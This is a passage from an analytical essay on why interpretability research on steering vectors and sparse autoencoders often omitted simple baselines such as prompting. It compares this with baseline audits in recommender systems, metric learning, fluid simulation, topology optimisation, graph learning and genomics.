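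The discussion then turned largely to manners and citations. The critic had at first thought the post discussed only two related works, because a formatting break hid the rest, and other readers objected to the complaint. In response, the researchers reorganised the section and added a paragraph on how task vectors differed from their method, but they did not add an experiment. One participant told a moderator that the forum should worry about how few experts still bothered to raise such points there. A later commenter thought it silly to hold a forum post to the standards of a journal.

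Both sides had reasonable arguments. A forum is useful because people can share unfinished work, and demanding full comparisons would discourage that. But readers had treated this unfinished work as a major advance. The criticism also concerned originality and a rival technique that required fine-tuning, so even a complete answer to it might not have included a comparison with prompting.

Forum readers can try a method themselves, which conference reviewers rarely have time to do. One reader tested whether activation addition needed a pair of words by comparing text steered with "Love" alone to text steered with "Love" minus "Hate", without knowing which was which. "Love" alone seemed more loving in 15 cases and the pair in 12, with the rest about equal. This was one person's judgement of a small sample, but it tested a simpler version of the method soon after publication. Another reader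 found a way to push the model towards French, which the researchers had tried and failed to do. Both experiments examined how activation addition worked, but neither compared it with prompting.

*My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, an early critique of contrast-consistent search cross-posted to LessWrong, criticised the headline improvement of about four percentage points as too small. If Burns and colleagues had not corrected the baseline's bias towards one answer, the improvement would have looked much larger and this criticism would have been harder to make. The case is good evidence that a fair comparison can hurt a paper's reception, even among readers who want fair comparisons.

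The forum may also have made the researchers more candid about their methods' weaknesses, even though its readers didn't insist on every baseline. One later critic of contrast-consistent search found the accompanying forum post substantially more nuanced than the conference paper, and recommended that other academics write such posts. Researchers have to persuade reviewers that a paper's result matters, but they can spend more space on doubts in a post.

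By late 2024, researchers were making the general complaint on the Alignment Forum too. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* reported that most steering methods did well on datasets made for them, but often hadn't been tested on common benchmarks or earlier papers' datasets. Its writers had worked on the study of how reliable contrastive activation addition is, so they had a stake in showing that such tests matter. But their complaint also implies that steering methods kept finding an audience without those tests.

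### Whose criticism counts

Researchers who criticised SAEs describe a different incentive, in which attention follows reputation. An AxBench co-author says that most negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight until influential people within the SAE movement expressed doubts, and that opinion then changed abruptly. In August 2024, he had warned that the field was converging on SAEs too early, with no record of practical success to justify it. By his account, people treated interpretability and SAEs as almost the same thing from 23 May 2024, when Golden Gate Claude was released, until 26 March 2025, when Smith and colleagues published their results.

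If he is right, an outsider could expect little reward for running the missing comparison, and prominent inventors had little reason to fear one. But he has a stake in the matter, since he helped to produce one of the neglected evaluations and admits to some sour grapes about the attention that Anthropic's ideas receive. The timing also fits another explanation, that opinion changed because three unfavourable results had accumulated, not because the last came from insiders. AxBench appeared in January 2025, the classifier study soon afterwards, and Google DeepMind's results in March. Two members of Google DeepMind's team had also co-written the classifier study, so insiders and outsiders were not entirely separate groups.

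Another critic blamed deference more directly. After Google DeepMind announced its change of direction, he wrote that the alignment community should reflect on its habit of treating certain researchers, such as Chris Olah, as geniuses. He thought the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable. The announcement also vindicated his own earlier choice, since he had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety and promoted other kinds of safety research instead.

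Deference could explain why readers accepted the Golden Gate examples without asking for a comparison with prompting. It explains the activation addition paper less easily, because most of that paper's success came before its authors had a comparable reputation in interpretability. It also doesn't explain why papers from the same team differ. Readers could have deferred to the same Anthropic team on SAE latents, but the team still published a comparison with ordinary probes.

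### Separation from the wider field

Casper has also argued that alignment researchers working on interpretability formed a small, close-knit community and read too little outside it. He had often heard its members advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. He thinks this led them to repeat and rename existing work. Machine-learning researchers had been studying "entangled" representations, in which one unit responds to several unrelated things, since at least 2012. Alignment researchers later studied much the same problem under the names "polysemanticity" and "superposition", and the two groups worked separately. He made a similar complaint about contrast-consistent search. He considered it a form of probing without labels and thought it should have been compared more fully with earlier probes of that kind.

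Casper had a personal interest in the literature he wanted people to read, having co-written a large survey of it. Some alignment researchers agreed with him, while others thought he had overstated his examples or undervalued describing an old problem in a new way. A new name can be useful if it leads people to ask better questions, but it also makes an older method harder to find for someone looking for a baseline.

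Conferences contributed to the separation too. A researcher in mechanistic interpretability explained that such work was hard to publish at conferences because it was often qualitative and didn't fit their usual benchmarks. A good supervisor might therefore steer a doctoral student away from it. If so, conferences' demand for numerical comparisons encouraged some researchers to publish where such comparisons weren't required, rather than making the field run more of them.

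Isolation from other fields is a good explanation for why papers omitted unfamiliar methods, but not for why they omitted prompting. An alignment researcher could easily not know that difference-in-means, with one correction, is a statistical method from 1936. Thinking of prompting takes no knowledge of another field, and Turner and colleagues discussed it at some length without comparing it with their own method.

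### A preference for elaborate techniques

Researchers' own enjoyment may matter more than rewards from other people. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the field, including the team itself, had a strong bias towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques. It said this often led to poor decisions, and that researchers can easily get excited about building something complicated that then loses to a baseline. The admission is more credible because it reflects badly on the team, but it also supported the team's case for the simpler approach it was now recommending.

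A researcher who finds activations fascinating and prompts dull will spend a free afternoon on another steering vector, even if every reviewer would welcome a prompt baseline. This preference explains better than career rewards do why a single paper may include the baseline in one experiment and omit it in another. Li and colleagues tested a prompt on their main benchmark, where they had to establish that their method worked, but left it out when they explored how far the effect extended. Turner and colleagues put great effort into studying how their wedding vector behaved at each of 48 layers, which only someone interested in the vector itself would ask about.

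Google DeepMind advises researchers to spend a few days trying simple methods such as prompting, steering and probes, and to develop a new technique only if those fall short on a task that matters. An afternoon's work on a prompt can change the project if it is done at the start, but after a team has spent six months on a method, it can only show whether those months were worthwhile.

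## The cost of tuning a baseline properly

Running a baseline once usually takes little work, but searching for its strongest fair version can take as much as developing the new method. In the wedding experiment by Turner and colleagues, the search for the best of 48 layers took 9,600 continuations. A single prompted run would have added 200 more, or about 2%. Trying 48 wordings, to give the prompt the same chance as the vector, would have doubled the total.

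### What tuning is worth

Suppose that two methods are equally good. Each has many possible settings, such as layers, learning rates or wordings, and across these settings the scores of each method average 70 with a standard deviation of 2. A team tries 50 settings of its own method and keeps the best, but tries only one setting of the other method. The score it can expect from the best of n settings is

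expected best = 70 + 2 × m(n)

Here m(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one draw and about 2.25 for 50. The team's own method would therefore score 74.5 on average and the other 70, a 4.5-point lead even though the two methods don't differ.

| Settings tried for the baseline | Baseline's expected score | Expected lead of a method with 50 settings |
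|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 72.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 73.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 73.7 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 74.5 | 0 |

The first few settings tried help most. Testing ten removes more than two-thirds of the new method's unfair lead over the baseline and takes a fifth of the work of a full search, so a team that can't run the full search can still get most of its benefit.

The example assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that the settings are independent, and that the baseline's one setting is picked at random. In practice, neighbouring settings tend to score alike, so 50 of them may amount to far fewer independent tries. Experienced researchers also choose better than at random, and both facts would shrink the lead. The lead would be larger for a method that is very sensitive to its settings, as steering is to its strength, reaching about 11 points if the standard deviation were 5.

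The reason the scores vary also matters. If some settings really are better, anyone who uses the winning one will get the 74.5, and the only problem is that the other method could have reached that score too. If the settings are all equally good and the scores differ by luck, the lead will disappear on new test questions. Researchers guard against this by choosing the setting on one set of data and reporting the score on another. That keeps luck in the choice of setting from inflating the reported score, but the comparison is still unfair when one method had 50 tries and the other had one.

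### A rule for measuring what SAEs add

Kantamneni, Engels and their co-authors designed their 2025 study of SAE probes with this problem in mind. They collected 113 yes-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained classifiers on its last-token activations, and repeated the main tests on a Llama model.

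Kantamneni and colleagues used five baselines. The first was logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, and the second was the same probe after principal component analysis had reduced the activations to fewer numbers. The third gave each text the label of the most similar training texts. The fourth, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees, and the fifth was a small neural network. The researchers tried ten settings of each, for up to 50 baseline configurations per dataset. For the SAE probes, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those.

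They then imagined someone who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best score on validation data, and uses it on new data. They worked out how well this person would do with and without SAE probes among the options:

gain from SAEs = test score of the best choice with SAE probes − test score of the best choice without them

In the "quiver of arrows" approach, researchers choose the method that does best on validation data, then measure it on test data. This stops them from training many sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods can lower the test score, because an SAE probe may look best on the validation data and then do worse on the test data. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was the best choice on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered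 the average test score.

The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when good training data were scarce. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, and in another test they made one class as rare as 5%. SAE probes were now the best choice on up to 40 datasets, but the average test score still didn't improve. In two further tests the validation data couldn't be trusted, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better when they mislabeled some training examples, and it was often worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. In one such case, a latent for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

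Even this study didn't treat SAEs and baselines identically. The researchers used layer 20 throughout because the baselines did best there. A forum reader objected that another layer might represent a concept in just a few latents, and that the wrong layer would hurt a sparse probe more than an ordinary one. The reply was that the choice did somewhat favour ordinary probes but probably didn't matter much. On the other hand, the researchers chose which SAEs to use based on average test scores, which gave SAEs a slight advantage.

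### Pooling across tokens

These results seemed to conflict with Anthropic's 2024 study of classifiers for text about biological weapons, which Kantamneni and colleagues read as showing a small advantage for SAE probes. One possible reason is that Anthropic used a single dataset, which may have been one of the few that suit SAEs. The other is that Anthropic's probes used the whole text by taking each latent's highest value across all tokens (max-pooling), so a latent for a dangerous pathogen would count even if the pathogen appeared only in the first line.

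Anthropic had pooled the baseline in the same way, taking the highest value of each number in the raw activations. This method suits latents much better than raw activations, so the comparison was less even-handed than it looks. A latent often stands for something recognisable, so its highest value shows whether that thing was present somewhere, while a single number in the activations usually has no particular meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on raw activations, it worked poorly.

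They then built a pooled baseline better suited to activations, which scores a text by

score = Σ wₜ (xₜ · v)

In this formula, xₜ is the list of activations at token t, and v is a direction like that of an ordinary probe. The weights wₜ add up to one and depend on a second learned direction, q, which determines how much each token counts. This extra list of numbers is the only addition to an ordinary probe. The researchers tested the probe on 60 of their datasets.

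| What the SAE probe used | What the baseline used | Datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value across all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens, whichever did better on validation data | Last token or all tokens, whichever did better on validation data | 8.7% |

More than half of the improvement in the second row came from using the whole text, which an ordinary probe can also do. A paper that stopped at that row could still have accurately reported that SAE probes win nine times as often once they use the whole text. In the last row, SAEs still have more wins than they started with, but 8.7% of 60 datasets is only about five wins, too few to say much about where SAEs help. Kantamneni and colleagues point to another study from 2025, on safety-related datasets, in which SAE probes that used every token beat baselines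 that used only one.

The researchers had been misled in the same way. While studying a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, they found an SAE latent that often disagreed with the labels, and many of the sentences it picked out did look ungrammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. They credited the SAE with this discovery until they found that an ordinary probe also picked out mislabelled sentences. The single latent did, however, classify the mislabelled sentences considerably more accurately than the probe.

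An earlier public write-up of the project had been more favourable to SAEs than the final paper, and the researchers concluded that "equivalent effort should be put into optimizing baselines". The pooled probe needed very little computing. Most of the effort went into realising that the first baseline used less of the text than the SAE probe, and then finding a kind of pooling that suited it.

### When the elaborate method was badly tuned

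AxBench, the benchmark on which prompting steered best, shows how a small budget affects tuning. Wu and colleagues tuned each method on only ten concepts. For methods that both detect and steer, they saved compute by choosing the settings that detected best, although good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. For methods that only steer, they held the steering strength constant during tuning and conceded that this might understate what steering can do.

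These shortcuts may have changed the order of the lower-ranked methods, but they can't explain why prompting came first, because the methods it beat received more tuning. The linear probe's grid for the smaller model had 192 combinations of settings, while prompting had no tuning.

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in 2026 that AxBench had been unfair to SAEs in particular, because it relied on poor descriptions of the latents. They instead labelled latents with tags from eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and looked for a tag that this share predicted well. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped latents with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. For each match, they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions, which produced 400 answers, compared with 140 per concept in AxBench.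 They used some of the instructions to choose the strength and the others to score it, and repeated this with different splits.

With tags from several of the forums, SAE steering scored close to AxBench's LoRA result of around 0.6 out of 2. This was more than three times the earlier SAE score, but prompting still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen had left one of the two layers and four of the forums out of the tuning to check that their method hadn't just been fitted to its test.

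It is less clear how much of the improvement came from tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues say they chose it separately for each concept. If so, both studies searched for a good strength but differed in how thoroughly they did it. The concepts also became easier. In AxBench, models had to work in "references to rental services and associated equipment", while a Stack Exchange tag can be as simple as "baseball". Prompting improved with the new labels too, which suggests that simpler concepts account for part of the gain. They probably don't account for all of it, because the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears.

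The near-tie with fine-tuning is weaker evidence than the gain over earlier SAE results. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their new concepts but took the LoRA score from AxBench, where the concepts were harder. Fine-tuning might have improved as much as prompting did on the new concepts. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning the model for the same tags and testing it on the same instructions. Their method also failed to steer a Llama model well. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat AxBench's SAE score as the best that SAEs can do. Most of the forums needed no more than 24 hours on a single data-centre machine.

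The AxBench team also improved its own losing methods within months. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed how they trained steering vectors and two kinds of lightweight fine-tuning. The earlier training only made the wanted answer more likely. The new training taught the model to prefer an answer containing the concept over an ordinary answer when steered towards the concept, and to prefer the ordinary answer when steered away from it. They also varied the steering strength at random during training, which made tuning much more stable, and did the same for the older training to keep the comparison fair.

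The new versions beat the old ones on four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and came substantially closer to prompting, though they still performed worse than it. When the task was to suppress a concept, they also withstood attacks that bypassed a prompt. A first comparison between methods is therefore likely to understate the performance of those its authors had least time to improve, whether simple or elaborate.

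### What the comparisons cost in money

AxBench's labelled training data cost about $4 for 500 concepts. Scoring the steered answers cost more, mostly because of tuning. With ten instructions and 14 strengths, a steering method produces 140 answers per concept, and each answer needs three ratings. For 500 concepts, that makes 210,000 ratings per method and layer. The judge model cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. If each rating took 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the total would be about $25. A prompt has no strength to tune, so rating its answers to the same ten instructions would cost less than $2.

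These sums leave out salaries and the cost of the computing needed to run the models. Wu and colleagues had limited computing resources, so they tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, and only on the smaller model. Still, the project's total budget was small enough that a university group could afford a large comparison of this kind in late 2024.

SAEs require a different kind of work, because researchers have to train them before comparing them with anything. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma models and a few layers of a third. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, there were over 2,000. The work took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (more than 20 million gigabytes), partly to retrain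 SAEs with different settings without running the language models again.

The AxBench co-author used that share to estimate that repeating the training would cost more than $200,000. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²². If a rented chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the training takes about 175,000 chip-hours, which would cost $210,000–350,000 at $1.20–2.00 an hour. The estimate may be too low even for the training alone, because it assumes faster, less precise arithmetic than Google DeepMind probably used.

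| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples for 500 concepts in AxBench | About $4 |
| Rating one steering method on 500 concepts at one layer | About $25 (estimate) |
| Rating prompted answers for the same concepts | Less than $2 (estimate) |
| Training all of Gemma Scope | $210,000–350,000 (estimate) |
| Average per SAE in Gemma Scope | $100–175 (estimate) |

The last row gives the average for one SAE rather than the total for the complete collection. Individual SAEs vary widely around that average, since the widest have over a million latents and trained on four times as much text as the narrowest. But other researchers' figures also suggest that training a single SAE is practical. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on one data-centre chip for an SAE on a language model, and Korznikov and colleagues needed about half that for theirs. Researchers needed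 the complete collection to trace a computation through every layer of a model, but only one SAE to test whether latents beat a linear probe on one task.

### Whether outsiders could have made the comparison sooner

Closed models were a more serious obstacle than cost. *Llama Scope* (2024), which introduced SAEs for every layer of an open Llama model, lists three main earlier projects on models with more than eight billion parameters. Two of them used closed models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which outsiders could neither steer nor probe. Lieberum and colleagues also say that closed models made this work harder to build on, and that SAEs are expensive to train, unlike steering vectors and probes. They were releasing a free collection of SAEs, so they had an interest in stressing the need for one, but the timing supports them.

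Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024, and Llama Scope followed in October. AxBench appeared the next January and the study of SAE probes in February. Both used Gemma Scope, and the probe study also used Llama Scope. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues say they preferred models with ready-made SAEs because this reduced training costs. The two best-known unfavourable comparisons came within about six months of Gemma Scope, the first open collection that made such comparisons easy.

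Outsiders could have started earlier on smaller models, though, and a few did. Cunningham and colleagues had trained SAEs on small open models by September 2023, so a comparison with linear probes was already possible then. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study of GPT-2 Small, which found that SAE latents were worse than neurons at separating different facts about places. Before their own work, they knew of only one other negative result on a practical task. Comparing SAE steering with prompting would have been less informative on such small models, because they follow instructions badly. The lack of open SAEs for capable chat models could therefore have delayed a convincing test of SAE steering until late 2024, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of comparisons with probes.

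Limited access to models also doesn't explain why the inventors of these methods omitted simple baselines. Anthropic had both Claude 3 Sonnet and the SAEs, and could have added prompted answers to its steering examples within minutes. Access was never an obstacle for steering vectors, since Turner and colleagues used GPT-2-XL and Li and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, both of which other researchers could download.

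### Weak baselines and missing ones

When a baseline took a lot of work or compute, researchers usually kept it in the results but put less into it, which left it weaker than it might have been. Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reused an old score for LoRA. Kantamneni and colleagues began with probes that used only one token, and improved them once the SAE results looked suspiciously good. Limited effort explains well why stronger versions were omitted, especially since a team has less reason to keep working on a baseline that its own method already beats.

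The time needed to tune a baseline could still lead a team to omit it altogether. Researchers might reason that a prompt written in five minutes would prove nothing, that finding a good one would take weeks, and that reporting no prompt is better than reporting a bad one. Turner and colleagues gave different reasons for preferring vectors to prompts, so there is no sign that they thought this way.

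The reasoning would also be mistaken, because a hasty prompt gives a lower bound on how well prompting can perform. If it loses, a better prompt might still have won, and researchers can report how little effort they put into it. If it beats a carefully tuned method, as the single-attempt prompts did in AxBench, more work on the prompt could only have widened its lead.

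## How often other machine learning fields omit simple baselines

The rewards for novelty and the effort of tuning affect all of machine learning. Interpretability research more often relies on case studies, aims at understanding and lacks agreed tasks. Comparisons with other fields can help separate these causes. If researchers neglect simple baselines just as often in fields with shared tasks where nobody claims to seek understanding, the last three causes explain less.

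Researchers complained about baselines long before steering vectors were introduced. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) cites a 2009 analysis of document search, which concluded that the improvements reported in many papers didn't add up to overall progress. Later audits found neglected baselines in several other fields, though more often weak than missing.

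### Language models and image generators

The LSTM, which dates from 1997, was the standard design before today's language models. By 2017, researchers had published newer designs with better scores. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned the LSTM and two of its successors with the same automatic tuner. The table shows how well each predicted a standard collection of news text (lower scores are better). The earlier results are the best they list, excluding work done at the same time as theirs.

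| Design | Earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 62.4 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest of the three designs, went from last to first. Tuning and better training methods improved it by 10.7 points, but improved the recurrent highway network by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues couldn't rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it heavily, which they called "nearly unavoidable during model development". On one of their other two datasets, the three designs performed almost equally well.

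Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, ran a similar test on generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. They tried 100 random settings for each of seven versions on four datasets and found no evidence that any version consistently beat one from the original 2014 paper. However, in their table, the Wasserstein GAN, a newer version, tied with that 2014 version on handwritten digits and had better average scores on the other three datasets. On faces, it scored 41.3 against 55.0, where lower is better. The study therefore gives stronger support to the claim that tuning can reverse a ranking than to the claim that the newer versions added nothing.

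GAN researchers also had no agreed score, and many compared pictures by eye. They therefore worked under some conditions that might seem unique to alignment research.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems suggest films, products or articles to users. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched four conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural networks for this task, but they could reproduce the results of only seven. They compared these seven, using the inventors' best settings, with simple methods such as recommending what similar users liked. They tried 35 settings for each simple method. Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural networks. The seventh beat all the simple methods by 10–20%, though its lead over a well-tuned linear method depended on the metric.

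Most of the faults were in baselines the papers had included. One paper compared its network with a nearest-neighbour method, but left out a standard correction for items with few ratings and didn't report how the method was tuned. It also omitted the trivial baseline of recommending the most popular items to everyone. On one of the paper's three datasets, that baseline put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the network.

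Another paper tuned only the neighbourhood size of its nearest-neighbour baseline. Later researchers used that paper's network as the method to beat, although simple methods outperformed it on one dataset and a linear method did on the other. A weak comparison in one paper can therefore mislead later researchers, even if each new paper correctly reports beating the last.

A larger version of the study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks. Poorly tuned baselines persisted despite the publicity. More than five years after the first study, *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found them in a newer group of papers, none of which shared the code for its baselines.

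Nobody proposed these networks as a way to understand anything, so that aim can't explain the weak baselines. Recommendation is a less clear test of whether agreeing on a task helps, because researchers agreed on the task but used many different metrics and more than 20 public datasets, most of which appeared in only one or two papers.

### Metric learning

Metric learning trains networks to place similar images close together. For years, researchers in the field used the same three datasets, and their papers often reported more than doubling the performance of a method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) compared 14 methods from 2006 to 2019, giving each the same network and 50 rounds of tuning. On photographs of birds, the 2006 method's closest match was correct 68.1% of the time, slightly more often than any newer method's. It trailed the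 best newer method by 3.7 percentage points on cars and 3.1 on products.

Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the old method's low published scores to a 2016 paper. The method learns from pairs of images, but that paper used only half as many pairs as there were images in each batch. For example, a batch of 32 images contains 496 possible pairs, and the method would learn from only 16 of them. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of running the method themselves.

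This case complicates the argument that agreed tasks lead to better comparisons. If the first published score for a baseline is too low, every paper that copies it repeats the error. The same could happen to steering papers that copy a prompting score from AxBench.

### Fluid equations

Engineers simulate air and water with numerical solvers, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do the same job faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every paper that compared the speed of such a network with a standard solver. They judged that 60 (79%) of the 76 papers claiming to beat the solver had used a weak baseline.

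McGreivy and Hakim required comparisons to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. They also required the solver to be an efficient one for that equation. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, the solver did better in seven. One network went from 24 times faster than its baseline to 10 times slower. Another had seemed about 1,000 times faster and was still seven times faster, so a method first tested against a weak baseline can still be useful.

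Three of the papers reported a comparison with a stronger solver in the main text or an appendix but highlighted a comparison with a weaker one in the abstract. Similarly, Li and colleagues left the few-shot prompt's better score out of their abstract.

McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that some papers omit comparisons altogether. They took a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that experts know to be slower than standard solvers on ordinary simulations. Only seven mentioned how its speed or computing requirements compared with a solver's. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 80% said so in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that authors tend to report the comparison when it favours them.

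The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the 76 papers were selected for making the comparison. Authors also have little reason to repeat that a method is slow if their readers already know it. But the other 53 papers are the closest parallel in these audits to a steering paper without a prompting baseline, and they suggest that authors may omit a comparison they expect to lose.

McGreivy and Hakim partly blame a lack of expertise, since choosing the fastest solver for an equation can be hard even for specialists. That explanation doesn't apply to alignment, because thinking of a prompt doesn't require such expertise. They also blame the rewards for positive results, which could affect both fields.

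### Audits from 2026

Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, adapted the two rules to topology optimisation, in which a computer decides where to put material in a structure such as a beam. They took a random sample of papers, 28 of which claimed that a learning-based method was faster. Language models judged that eight of the 28 (29%) broke the rules, all by comparing designs of unequal quality. When Yang and Wang reviewed the verdicts themselves, they counted 11 failures.

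Yang and Wang also tested released code for eight methods, two of them in depth. Published timings implied that one of these two was 134 times faster than conventional optimisation. On Yang and Wang's computer, it was 78.6 times faster. The advantage fell to 18.6 times with a more efficient version of the same conventional method, and to 3.5 times when they stopped that method as soon as its design was as good as the tested method's. The last figure is a best case for the conventional method, because they found the stopping point only after the runs. The overall results were mixed, and two of the other six methods kept their advantage.

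Graph machine learning makes predictions about networks such as molecules or linked documents. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it examined reported a significantly worse score for at least one baseline than another paper had already published for the same method. The problem was less common on a benchmark with a maintained leaderboard, where researchers could easily look up the best score. This is some evidence that shared tasks help if somebody keeps the scores up to date.

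The 67.1% is the share of papers with at least one score that was too low, not the share of baselines that were weak. If 5% of scores were too low and each paper reported 20 of them, about 64% of papers would contain at least one by chance. On the worst dataset, 29.6% of individual results were too low.

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, asked how good a baseline could have been. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep-learning method. A language model then wrote a baseline for each task, which they scored by

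strength = (baseline − trivial prediction) / (published method − trivial prediction)

The median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method. A baseline with a strength of 95.5% can still trail the published method by a useful margin. For example, if guessing scored 50% and the published method 90%, the baseline would score 88.2%.

These baselines were not always simple. The language model could use anything that ran within 30 minutes without a graphics chip or a pretrained model, and 47 of the 157 working programs used a neural-network library. For most tasks, it also had access to the score it had to match. Ellington and colleagues found that strong alternatives were often available, but they didn't count how many of the papers had already included a good baseline.

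### Interpretability in genomics

Genomics researchers use many of the same interpretability tools as alignment researchers, including SAEs, but they use them to learn about DNA rather than to make AI systems safe. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. Of these, 86% used only one interpretability method, nearly half relied on visual inspection to check the explanations, and only 2.81% tested them in a laboratory. Most papers showed one to three successes and didn't say how many other cases the researchers had looked at.

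One of the researchers checked the language model's answers for 100 papers and agreed with 98% of the answers, so misreadings are unlikely to have changed the overall result. The selection of papers is a more likely source of error. Zhou and colleagues searched abstracts for terms such as "feature importance" and "attention mechanism", which could have brought in papers where interpretability was a side issue and one method was enough.

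They also showed that a few good examples can hide a method's failures. They trained three models to predict where five proteins bind to DNA, and used five methods to find which letters of the DNA mattered most. No two methods' rankings had an average correlation above 0.4. For one protein with a long, clear binding site, all five methods usually pointed to roughly the right place. For two others, the methods almost always failed on the model shown in most detail, but it was still easy to find examples that looked convincing.

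Researchers outside alignment also rely on selected examples, so no single laboratory's culture can explain the practice. The survey is less useful for testing whether the aim of understanding affects this practice, because genomics researchers share that aim.

Using a single interpretability method is also different from omitting a simple baseline. A genomics paper could try five complex methods without comparing them with a simple search for short sequences that occur unusually often near binding sites. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three interpretability methods and comparing them with random scores, but the additional methods are rivals and the random scores are a control, so neither is a simple baseline.

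### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Audit | What it counted | Share | What it could not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, first study | Networks that simple methods often beat | 6 of 7 | Methods it could not reproduce |
| McGreivy and Hakim | Slow solver or unequal accuracy | 79% of 76 | Papers without a standard solver as baseline |
| Yang and Wang | Unequal quality or slow solver | 29% of 28 | Slow solvers that the text didn't reveal |
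| *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* | At least one baseline score below a published one | 67.1% | Baselines that every paper had tuned badly |
| Ellington and colleagues | Published methods that an automatic baseline matched or beat | 12 of 36 | Papers without public data |
| Zhou and colleagues | Papers with a single interpretability method | 86% of 3,575 | Whether a simple baseline was present |

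Genomics does not necessarily have the worst baselines of the fields in this table, nor topology optimisation the best. McGreivy and Hakim excluded papers with no baseline, so they would not have counted a fluid-dynamics equivalent of Turner and colleagues' wedding experiment. If researchers in that field responded to criticism by dropping their weak baselines instead of improving them, the 79% would fall.

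The rates also depend on how auditors treat doubtful cases. Yang and Wang's language models gave many papers a "partial" verdict, meaning the evidence was incomplete or suggested a problem. Counting these as failures raises the rate from 29% to 86%. Doing the same for McGreivy and Hakim's papers raises theirs only from 79% to 82%. Two language models judging the same papers in Yang and Wang's audit often disagreed on both rules, and the conventional solver's efficiency could not be judged for 15 of the 28 claims. Yang and Wang warn against comparing their rate with McGreivy and Hakim's 79%.

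In their first study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that simple methods often beat six of the seven networks they could test, but they couldn't test the other 11 of the original 18. The share of all 18 that simple methods often beat could be anywhere from 33%, if none of those 11 would have lost, to 94%, if all of them would have.

Finally, auditors tend to choose fields they already suspect. McGreivy and Hakim had noticed both faults before they began counting, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cited earlier evidence of problems in their own field. These audits therefore show that neglected baselines are a recurring problem, but not how common they are across machine learning as a whole.

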